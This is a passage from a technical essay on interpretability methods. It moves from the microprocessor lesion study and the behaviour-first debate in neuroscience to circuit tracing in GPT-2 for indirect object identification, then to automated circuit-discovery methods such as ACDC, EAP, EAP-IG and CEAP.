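The other methods produced results that looked a lot like brain data. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel displayed had a certain brightness, much as visual neurons respond more to certain stimuli. But the five examples Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms similar to brain waves, but these rhythms were side effects of the computation.

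Some findings were correct. An analysis of the wiring around three registers identified a group of transistors that store bits, although it also sorted the transistors into "types" when the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test examined whether activity in one region predicts activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

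Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. They found that some of these followed the chip's clock and the line that switches between reading and writing memory, but only by comparing the six signals with 25 whose meaning they already knew. Lindsay (2022) warns in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that analysts who know the right answer when testing a method may credit the method with conclusions that their own knowledge helped them reach.

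### The case for studying behaviour first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, cite the chip study in support of a broader claim. They say that altering neurons can show what causes a behaviour but not the process that produces it, and conclude that behavioural research should "for the most part" come before research on the brain's parts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found this obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began to argue about it.

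One of their examples is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Jeffress proposed a way to turn this time difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along delay lines of various lengths to cells that fire only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the cell that fires is the one whose line from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer. Researchers later found delay lines and coincidence-detecting cells in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could have understood this circuit from recordings and anatomy alone. (Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure, so a description of the task doesn't determine the mechanism.)

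Their example of electric fish is closer to the problem of choosing a dataset. These fish sense nearby objects through distortions in an electric field they generate. For years researchers tested them with distortions across the whole body, which the fish treat as signals from other fish. Others then tracked hunting fish and calculated that prey causes small, local distortions. When researchers applied distortions like these, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that earlier experiments had missed. Researchers in this field already took behaviour seriously, but their earlier stimuli didn't cover hunting.

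Krakauer and colleagues say the chip study covered only ten seconds of activity without a player, which isn't real behaviour. They add that recording a complete game wouldn't have helped, because there would still be no hypothesis to test. They suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game to learn where the figures are on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip meets these requirements.

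Studying the game more closely would mostly have taught the engineer about the program, and probably would not have led her to the adder. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, and the same chip runs Space Invaders when it reads a different one. She could have reasoned that a machine that keeps score must store and add numbers, which is some progress. But if she had then looked for the part of the chip that moves the barrels, she would have found nothing, because a barrel's position is just another number that passes through the general-purpose registers.

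The behaviour has to match the system's working parts. In a thought experiment from 2014, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few that have trouble only with video. She finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. This crude method works because the computer has a separate component for displaying pictures. It still doesn't explain how the card works, and Jonas and Kording likewise consider locating a function only the first step towards understanding it.

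### Single removals

The failure may also have come from disabling only one transistor at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) examined this possibility in a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network receives 12 numbers that summarise the screen and picks one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

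One of its output units stands for "no action", and a connection from this unit to itself keeps its activity low. Cutting that connection did more damage than any other single cut, because the unit then dominated the other outputs and the network stopped acting. But removing the whole unit, including that connection, did little harm. The damage also disappeared when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut both the self-connection and a second connection that excites the unit.

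They dealt with such cases by using Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations of removals. Here is a simplified version with invented scores:

| | Exciting connection intact | Exciting connection cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-connection intact** | 300 | 300 |
| **Self-connection cut** | 100 | 300 |

Cutting only the self-connection lowers the score from 300 to 100, so by this measure it is worth 200 points. Cutting only the exciting connection changes nothing, so it is worth 0. The Shapley value instead averages what a connection adds with and without the other one present. The self-connection adds 200 when the exciting connection is there and 0 when it isn't, so its value is 100. The exciting connection adds 0 when the self-connection is there and −200 when it isn't, so its value is −100. This average includes the harm the exciting connection does when the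 self-connection is absent, which single cuts don't measure.

The same approach might reveal transistors that back each other up among the 1,565 that seemed to do nothing, though the chip has over six million pairs to test. It wouldn't correct the mistake about Donkey Kong, because even a perfectly fair ranking of transistors by their contribution to the game would include parts of the adder without showing that they add. Fakhar and Hilgetag themselves say that a Shapley value doesn't show what a part computes. They could explain their network because they also looked at its activity and knew which action each output unit stood for.

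### What the chip study can settle

The games were a poor choice of behaviour, and removing one transistor at a time had its own limits. It is harder to say whether researchers also need a description beforehand, because Jonas and Kording never repeated the lesions with a program that only adds, or with an engineer's description to guide them. They say that cleaner separation of computations, better theories and better data analysis would have helped, but their experiment can't show how much each would have contributed. The effects of the first two are also hard to separate, since a researcher who has never thought of adders has little reason to write a program that only adds.

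Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a reply to the chip study, suggests working out what each module of the chip does and combining this with the wiring diagram. The resulting explanation might satisfy an engineer without referring to games. But this approach requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins, which nobody knows for the brain.

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki goes further and wants research to start from the brain and derive psychological concepts from it. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reject this as a general programme. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, raises a more practical difficulty for Krakauer and colleagues: most behaviours have no formal theory to guide experiments. In one study he describes, four people wore moulds that changed the shape of their outer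 ears. At first they could hardly tell how high up a sound was coming from, but they recovered over several weeks and had no new trouble when the moulds came out. This suggests that the brain can store more than one map of sound and switch between them. Froemke thinks a theory may become possible only after artificial tests like this one.

On balance, the chip study supports the modest conclusion that researchers need behaviours that use some of a system's operations but not others, and some idea of what those operations might be. They can get that idea from theory or earlier experiments.

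### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Like Jonas and Kording, circuit researchers choose the behaviour to study from outside the system and usually test one connection at a time. A head that seems to pick out "Mary" may do a more general job that the Mary-and-John sentences rely on, just as Donkey Kong relies on the adder. Testing the head on unrelated tasks helps guard against misreading its role.

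The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the chip gets its games from a separate program, whereas training builds a network's abilities into its weights. A network trained only on Donkey Kong might well have a part for barrels, so the absence of game-specific parts on the chip is weak evidence about whether networks have task-specific ones.

Patching also tends to be less disruptive than forcing a transistor on. When the replacement value comes from a similar sentence, most of the components that handle grammar keep working, so they are less likely to dominate the results as the 1,560 all-purpose transistors did. The choice of replacement can still matter a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.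 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found much better agreement between setting parts to zero and setting them to their average value, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between the resulting drops in accuracy. Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on, and forcing them off might have given different counts.

Some researchers now remove more than one part of a language model at a time. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components and partly removes many of the supposedly unimportant ones together. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method chooses some at random and also searches for the ones that do the most damage.

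Networks also lack the chip's list of known parts. Hu and colleagues point out that even the features researchers extract from a network's activity are not the only way to divide it up. Lindsay sees an advantage in having no known answer to check against, because researchers then have to test an explanation by predicting the results of new experiments. Someone who had never seen the chip's blueprint could do the same, testing the idea that a transistor handles a carry by predicting that damaging it will make the chip get 8 + 8 wrong but still get 5 + 2 right.

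## Indirect object identification: tracing a circuit by hand from a stated task

Researchers can design better experiments when they have some idea of how a system works. Wang and colleagues, who traced the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, say they chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, remove any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. They list these steps in their paper before describing any part of the circuit. They don't say whether they wrote the steps down before they began tracing, but they must have had a rough version by then, since it helped them choose the task.

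### From the answer back to the names

The trace runs backwards. Wang and colleagues first looked for attention heads that affect the output directly. Ordinary patching can't isolate these, because a change to one head also changes every later head that receives its output. They therefore introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the internal values of both runs.
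2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head its value from the unrelated-names run and hold all the other heads at their original values.
3. Record what now arrives at a chosen destination, such as the final output or one input of a later head.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only that destination changed, and measure the score.

This comes close to the definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, take from the philosophy of science: X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. (In path patching the feedforward layers along the way don't stay fixed.)

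Only a few of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the score most. At the final "to", these heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they passed the stored information for a name through each head's copying step alone. The same name came out among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. These three heads, which they called name movers, match the last step of the procedure.

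Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention weights depend on how well two of its inputs, the query and the key, match. The query comes from the position that receives information (here "to"), and each earlier word has its own key. The head's third input, the value, is the content it copies. Wang and colleagues traced only the query. The value seemed to be just the name, and they reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. This makes sense given their description of the task, because when the model processes "Mary" it has no information yet about which name will be repeated. But they had therefore relied on the description to rule out the key, one of the two inputs through which anything could influence the name movers' attention.

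Four heads turned out to affect the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. These heads in turn get their information from the second "John", where the team found two ways in which the model registers a repeat. Some heads attend from the second "John" straight back to the first. Others, the induction heads, attend to the word *after* the first "John". They depend on still earlier heads that mark each word with the one before it. In the finished circuit the 26 heads fall into seven groups:

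| Group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that mark to link the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
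| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

### Heads and signals that the steps didn't predict

Nothing in the three steps suggests the last two rows. The negative name movers showed up in the first round of path patching, because patching them *raised* the score. They attend to names as the name movers do, but make the model less likely to output them. Wang and colleagues guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McDougall and colleagues later identified a more general role for one of them, head 10.7, as a "copy-suppression" head that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text.

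The team found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The score fell by only 5%, far less than expected, because other heads took over. The team kept the eight heads with the largest effects that weren't already in a group, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two copy both names about equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The researchers guess that GPT-2 became robust to missing pieces because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

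The S-inhibition heads differ from the description in a less obvious way. "Remove any name that appears twice" suggests that these heads pass on the name "John". They could also pass on a place, so that the name movers avoid whatever word stands there. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the name, the place or both pointed the other way, and patched the four heads' outputs from them:

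| Information from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Right place, right name | 3.55 |
| Right place, wrong name | 1.77 |
| Wrong place, right name | −0.99 |
| Wrong place, wrong name | −3.16 |

A negative value means the model prefers "John". The team found that the score is roughly 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, so the place counts more than twice as much as the name.

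They could not work out how the model encodes the place. Adding text to the start of the sentence made no difference, so they expected the model to use mostly the distance between the two "Johns". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model instead registers whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The paper used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal activity into features, ideally with one meaning each. Three features in layer 5 mattered for the task, and all three seemed to respond to repeated words that had previously stood next to "and".

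Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the autoencoder by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". They first took the replacement values from sentences with new names and with extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but with that name on the same side of "and". About 93% of the logit difference remained. When they instead took the values from sentences that were identical except for "alongside" in place of "and", only 43% remained.

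### What the score and the altered sentences left out

Wang and colleagues' own patching could hardly have revealed the role of "and". They replaced the names but kept the rest of each sentence, including "and", and patching does not detect the effect of anything the original and altered sentences share.

The same applies to how they removed heads when testing the circuit. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template, to keep grammatical information that has nothing to do with choosing a name. In effect, the circuit gets the grammar from outside. It also runs with every feedforward layer switched on. Removing all of these layers except the first lowers the score to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

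The first step of the procedure is to find all the names, but none of the seven groups of heads does this. The duplicate-token heads come closest, but two of the three respond just as well to repeats in strings of random tokens. The experiment can't show whether GPT-2 small has no separate step for finding names or has one that went undetected because every altered sentence had names in the same slots.

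The metric also misses any head that raises the logits of both names equally, although such a head can affect whether a name comes next. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains, the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so an average of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". But "Mary" has an average probability of only 49%. "John" gets very little, so about half of the probability goes to other words, presumably ones like "the" or "her".

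The score and the sentences suit the question Wang and colleagues asked, because they isolate how the model picks one name over the other. But the result explains only part of how GPT-2 completes the sentence.

### Three tests and a later fourth

The 26-head circuit has an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness is 87%, calculated as a plain ratio without subtracting the empty circuit's score. Wang and colleagues knew from the backup heads that a circuit could score well on this measure and still be incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism.

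Their completeness test, which is meant to catch such cases, removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should match whichever heads are removed. In the example, removing all the heads in the known circuit leaves nothing of it, while the full model can still do the task with its second copy. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. A search that built the set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit is incomplete by the researchers' own standard. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

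A circuit is minimal if every head in it contributes to the score. To test a head, the researcher looks for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. For head 5.5, for example, removing the other three induction heads leaves the circuit with a score of 2.12, and removing 5.5 as well lowers it to 0.97. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the full score. The test is lenient, though, because the researcher can choose a different set for each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 passed because, with the most favourable set removed, they moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

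The team also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, so it was the better circuit by faithfulness alone. But it did much worse on the completeness tests that used random sets and whole groups of heads.

They then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeats, repeating *both* names should cause errors. They added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that repeats matter, but it also shows that the three steps don't fully describe the model's rule. Taken literally,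 they remove both names and leave nothing to output, yet GPT-2 still picked "Mary" more than three times out of four. The rival rule, "return an earlier name that differs from the last one", would have picked "Mary" every time, so the model's behaviour lies between the two.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit separately on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and sentences it gets wrong. The circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. In most of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right name. A gap remained when the researchers compared mistakes with right answers that were equally close calls. This comparison matters because mistakes may tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance might flip.

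They next searched for heads to add back. With 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new sentences, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads changed the name movers' queries, and others changed their *keys*, the route that Wang and colleagues had set aside. The original trace probably missed these heads because it ranked heads by their average effect on the score, and the model makes a mistake in fewer than one sentence in a hundred.

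### A pattern for later studies

Despite these gaps, the study set the pattern for much of what followed. It showed that researchers could start from a one-sentence task, trace a behaviour from a model's output back to its input, and name the heads by what they do. Automatic methods took over its dataset, its metric and often its list of heads, which serves as an answer key. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* still uses the published circuit in this way, as a set of parts with roles that other people have already settled. The circuit is so well known that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) can print an answer in which GPT-5 describes its main groups and gives head numbers, though GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic. (Most of the team was at Redwood Research.)

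Scoring new methods against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found carries over the assumptions behind that circuit, because a method gets a good score for finding the same heads but no credit for finding that the task is really two tasks. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the names in both orders, with the answer either first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"), and averaged over the two.

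### Tracing one sentence at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to the task with ACC++ (named after "attention-causal communication"), a method that traces each sentence separately. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that change the answer when the names change, whereas ACC++ is meant to explain why a head attends where it does in a single run, without using an altered sentence.

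Take head 9.9, which attends from "to" to "Mary". The method works as follows:

1. Pick the head and the two words.
2. Split the residual stream at "to" into the contributions of all earlier parts of the model. This is possible because the stream is a sum.
3. Split each contribution again by direction. A head's attention depends on only some aspects of the stream, and a standard technique for breaking up a matrix (singular value decomposition) turns the head's query and key weights into a list of them. In GPT-2 small each head has 64. Every combination of a source and a direction is a candidate signal.
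4. Rank the candidates by how much they raise the attention on "Mary" compared with the other words. Remove the strongest, recompute the attention, and go on removing until it falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the keys, the other side of the match.
6. Keep the removed signals as edges. Where a signal comes from another attention head, apply the same steps to that head, and continue until there is nothing left to trace.

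For this task, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. The final "to" in the running example is the 14th token, so the threshold is 2.5 / 14 = 0.18, compared with the 0.07 that each token would get if attention were spread evenly. Suppose head 9.9 starts with 0.60 on "Mary". If removing the strongest signal lowers this to 0.35, the next to 0.22 and a third to 0.12, which is below the threshold, the method stops and keeps those three signals.

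Step 4 is a calculation about a single attention weight, so it doesn't show whether the signals affect the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this by changing the signals in the running model, which affected task performance more than changing random signals did. The circuits are also fairly small, averaging 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

ACC++ doesn't compare a sentence against a second one, so it can pick up links that respond to the sentence frame. It still needs part of a task description, because each trace starts from the parts of the model that directly raise a chosen output, such as the right name. Franco and colleagues also traced only sentences that the model completed correctly, so their traces, like Wang and colleagues' score, don't explain the model's mistakes.

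### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues used the same two name orders and 15 wordings as Wang and colleagues, with 100 sentences for each combination of order and wording, or 3,000 in all. They ran the sentences through GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (a model of similar size) and the larger Gemma-2 2B. They defined the distance between two circuits as the fraction of their edge-direction pairs that the circuits don't share. If each circuit has 150 pairs and they share 100, there are 200 different pairs, and the distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. A clustering program then grouped the circuits by distance, without using the labels for order or wording.

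GPT-2 small's circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small groups based on wording, mostly regardless of name order. One pair of wordings suggests why. "While Jack and Lewis were commuting **to** the station, Jack gave a snack **to**" contains "to" twice, while "While Marco and William were working at the store, Marco gave a computer **to**" contains it once. In the first sentence, head 4.5 has an additional role at the last "to", perhaps distinguishing it from the earlier one. Gemma-2 2B's circuits showed some tendency to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

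The groups stand out more when Franco and colleagues include the signals than when they compare only lists of heads and feedforward layers. For example, head 9.9 belongs to GPT-2's circuit in both orders and copies the answer in both. But the combined signals that reach its query in one order point partly in the opposite direction from those in the other, and the signals that reach its keys have almost nothing in common.

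Franco and colleagues interpreted these signals in one typical circuit from each group. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer, "Kelly", is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to". Head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer, "Justin", is the first name, so this route isn't available. Head 9.9 instead receives vaguer signals about parallel structure, such as one for tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already described a similar "second item" route after tracing two sentences with a different method.

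The mark on "Kelly" is in the key, so this is again the route that Wang and colleagues left out. They had some reason to, since at "Kelly" the model has no information yet about which name will be repeated. But it can detect that "Kelly" is the second of two names, which is enough with the right query.

The same signal is also strong in computer code, for example on the "2" in "a1, a2, a3". It seems to be a general signal for the second of several parallel things, and the model uses it for this task.

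### How far to trust the labels

A language model writes descriptions such as "second item in a parallel pair". For each signal, the program collects the 40 passages of ordinary text where the signal is strongest, and the model briefly describes what they have in common. A different model is then given 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones and judges which fit the description. Franco and colleagues call a signal interpretable if this judge accepts the collected passages more often than the random ones by a statistically significant margin. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small are interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

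This is a low standard. The judge's median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small and 60% for Gemma-2 2B, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the descriptions of head 9.9's signals, and those descriptions were not scored this way. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive. The grouping by name order is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any labels.

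The method has other gaps. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a lower one gives larger circuits. When a signal comes from a feedforward layer, the trace stops there, without showing what made the layer produce it. That matters for this task, because feedforward layers seem to do the step that was missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit. In both name orders, five of them (0, 1, 2, 7 and 8) mark the answer as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" helps the name movers find it. If the labels are right, GPT-2 small does find the names, and the altered sentences had hidden this. (ACC++ can also trace quite different prompts, such as a question about a state capital.)

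### One task or two?

The original description remains largely accurate about how the model produces its output. Name movers copy the answer, S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from the repeated name, and other heads detect the repeat. Later studies have added to these findings without overturning them. The description was least accurate about how the model picks out the right name, because "remove the repeated name" covers several cues: the name itself, which side of "and" it is on, and sometimes whether the answer comes first or second in the pair.

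It is debatable whether GPT-2 small therefore has two mechanisms. There is arguably one, with two sets of inputs, if a mechanism is defined by its heads, but probably two if it is defined by its steps. "Take the second of the pair" and "take the one that fits the parallel structure" are different instructions and should fail on different sentences. An easy test would be to change "and" to "alongside", which should do more damage when the answer comes second if that order depends on recognising a pair. Kissane and colleagues' 43% is an average, so it doesn't settle the question, but splitting their result by name order might.

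The answer also depends on the model, which the description alone can't show. "Sentences where the answer is the name that isn't repeated" sounds like the same task for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but it divides naturally by name order in one model and by wording in the other. Rai and colleagues' tests on variants of the task also suggest that one description can cover more than one circuit.

Franco and colleagues could recognise the split in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had included both name orders and labelled them. With only the answer-first order, the clustering would have found a single group and missed the "second item" route. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits also form groups, but these groups match neither of the labels, so the sentences must differ in some other way that nobody has yet described.

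## Subject-verb agreement: automatic search and what researchers still choose

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, deciding after each experiment which heads to examine next. Programs can now do most of this searching, and subject-verb agreement is a convenient task for seeing how these programs work. A competent model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The book on the table", and "are" to "is" after "The books on the table". Agreeing with the nearest noun, "table", would give the wrong verb in the second example, so the model has to find the verb's subject.

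Each sentence can serve as the other's counterfactual prompt. The usual metric is the total probability of singular verbs minus the total probability of plural verbs. If those totals are 0.5 and 0.1, the metric is 0.4.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the program that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the model's whole graph and removes as much of it as it can. It begins at the output, tests each edge that leads there, and works back node by node to the input. It tests an edge by patching in the value from the counterfactual prompt, and removes the edge for good if

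D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Here G is the full model and H is what is left of the graph so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far H's predictions are from G's and is zero when they are identical. The researcher sets the threshold τ.

Suppose the full model gives "is" a probability of 0.80 and "are" 0.20, no other word is in play, and the threshold is 0.01:

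| Edge tested | "is" / "are" without it | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0 | 0.001 | Removed |
| B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.193 | Kept |
| C | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Removed |

The threshold limits the loss from each removal separately, so many small losses can still add up. The result can also depend on the order in which the program tests edges. If two edges each carry the information that "book" is singular, the program removes the first one it tests, because the second still supplies that information, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

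### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow even for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against ACDC, estimates all the effects together. The program runs the model once on each prompt and records every edge's value. It then makes one backward pass, a calculation familiar from training, which gives the slope of the metric for every internal value, meaning how fast the metric changes as that value changes. The score is

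EAP score = (a − a′) × slope at the original prompt

where a is the edge's value on the original prompt and a′ its value on the counterfactual. (An edge carries many numbers, so the program does this for each and adds the results.) If the value is 5 on one prompt and 0 on the other, and the slope is 0.02, EAP predicts that patching the edge will lower the metric by 0.1. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

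Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores are rough estimates, accounting for only 27% of the variation in the real effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. Still, averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

A slope measured at one point can mislead. Once a model is nearly certain of "is", the metric may be flat there, and an edge that helped to produce the certainty gets a score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the slope over several points between the two prompts. No word lies halfway between "books" and "book", but the program can blend the lists of numbers that encode them. This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

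EAP-IG score = (a − a′) × average slope over the blended prompts

The average treats every step between the prompts equally, even if the edge's value hardly moves in one step and jumps in the next. CEAP (conductance-based EAP), from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiplies each slope by the change that occurs in that step:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in the edge's value × slope in that step)

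Here are three invented edges, two of them adapted from a counterexample by Wu and colleagues. The input moves from "books" to "book" in three steps, and the effects are in percentage points:

| Edge | Change in value at each step | Slope at each step | Effect of patching | EAP | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |
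| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Edge B's value changes by 5 in total. EAP multiplies this by the last slope, 1, to get 5. EAP-IG multiplies it by the average slope, 2/3, to get 3.3. CEAP adds 1 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 1 to get 2, which is correct. EAP ranks the three edges in reverse order, and EAP-IG still wrongly places B above C.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the effects of edges simply add up, CEAP always ranks the edges correctly and EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. In a real network the effects don't add up this way, and patching one edge changes what arrives on others. This may be why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's in their tests.

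EAP-IG worked much better than EAP on subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 small with 2,000 agreement sentences. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, the circuits were empty once the program had discarded edges that led nowhere. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to an edge the circuit needs, the one from the input to the first feedforward layer.

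### Choices the researcher makes first

ACDC automates only the search. Researchers still choose the behaviour, the dataset, the metric and the counterfactual prompts, and decide whether to divide the network into heads, neurons or something else. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit task by some of these choices, namely pairs of inputs that differ minimally and a metric.

A dataset for subject-verb agreement could contain only sentence openings like "The book on the table", or it could also include ones like "The teachers the parent", where the next verb agrees with "parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"). Wu and colleagues used 15 such sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version.

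A metric that compares only "is" with "are" will miss an edge that affects only "has" and "have". KL divergence compares the probabilities of all words, so researchers don't need to list verbs. But EAP can't use KL divergence, because the divergence has zero slope at the original prompt. Wu and colleagues also got infinite values on Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities down to zero.

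Researchers also choose the counterfactual prompt. Changing "book" to "books" traces how the subject's number reaches the verb, while changing "table" to "tables" traces how far a noun that should be irrelevant interferes. Conmy and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values can strongly affect the result. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits they knew, because each network had been compiled from a known algorithm. ACDC did poorly when it replaced internal values with those from counterfactual inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

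Technical settings also affect which circuit the search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and what it substitutes for the removed edges. On the year-completion task in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared 3 edges. Both circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well.

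### New samples and new wording

Even with every setting fixed, a circuit can change when researchers draw new sentences. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, without estimates, and found that an edge's effect varied from input to input by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. When the researchers resampled their datasets, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. (Overlap here means the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

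CEAP reduces this resampling variance. For each of three tasks (agreement, Mary-and-John sentences and year completion), Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They did this in four models, separately for each sentence frame. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, so the original differences were partly noise from a poor scoring rule.

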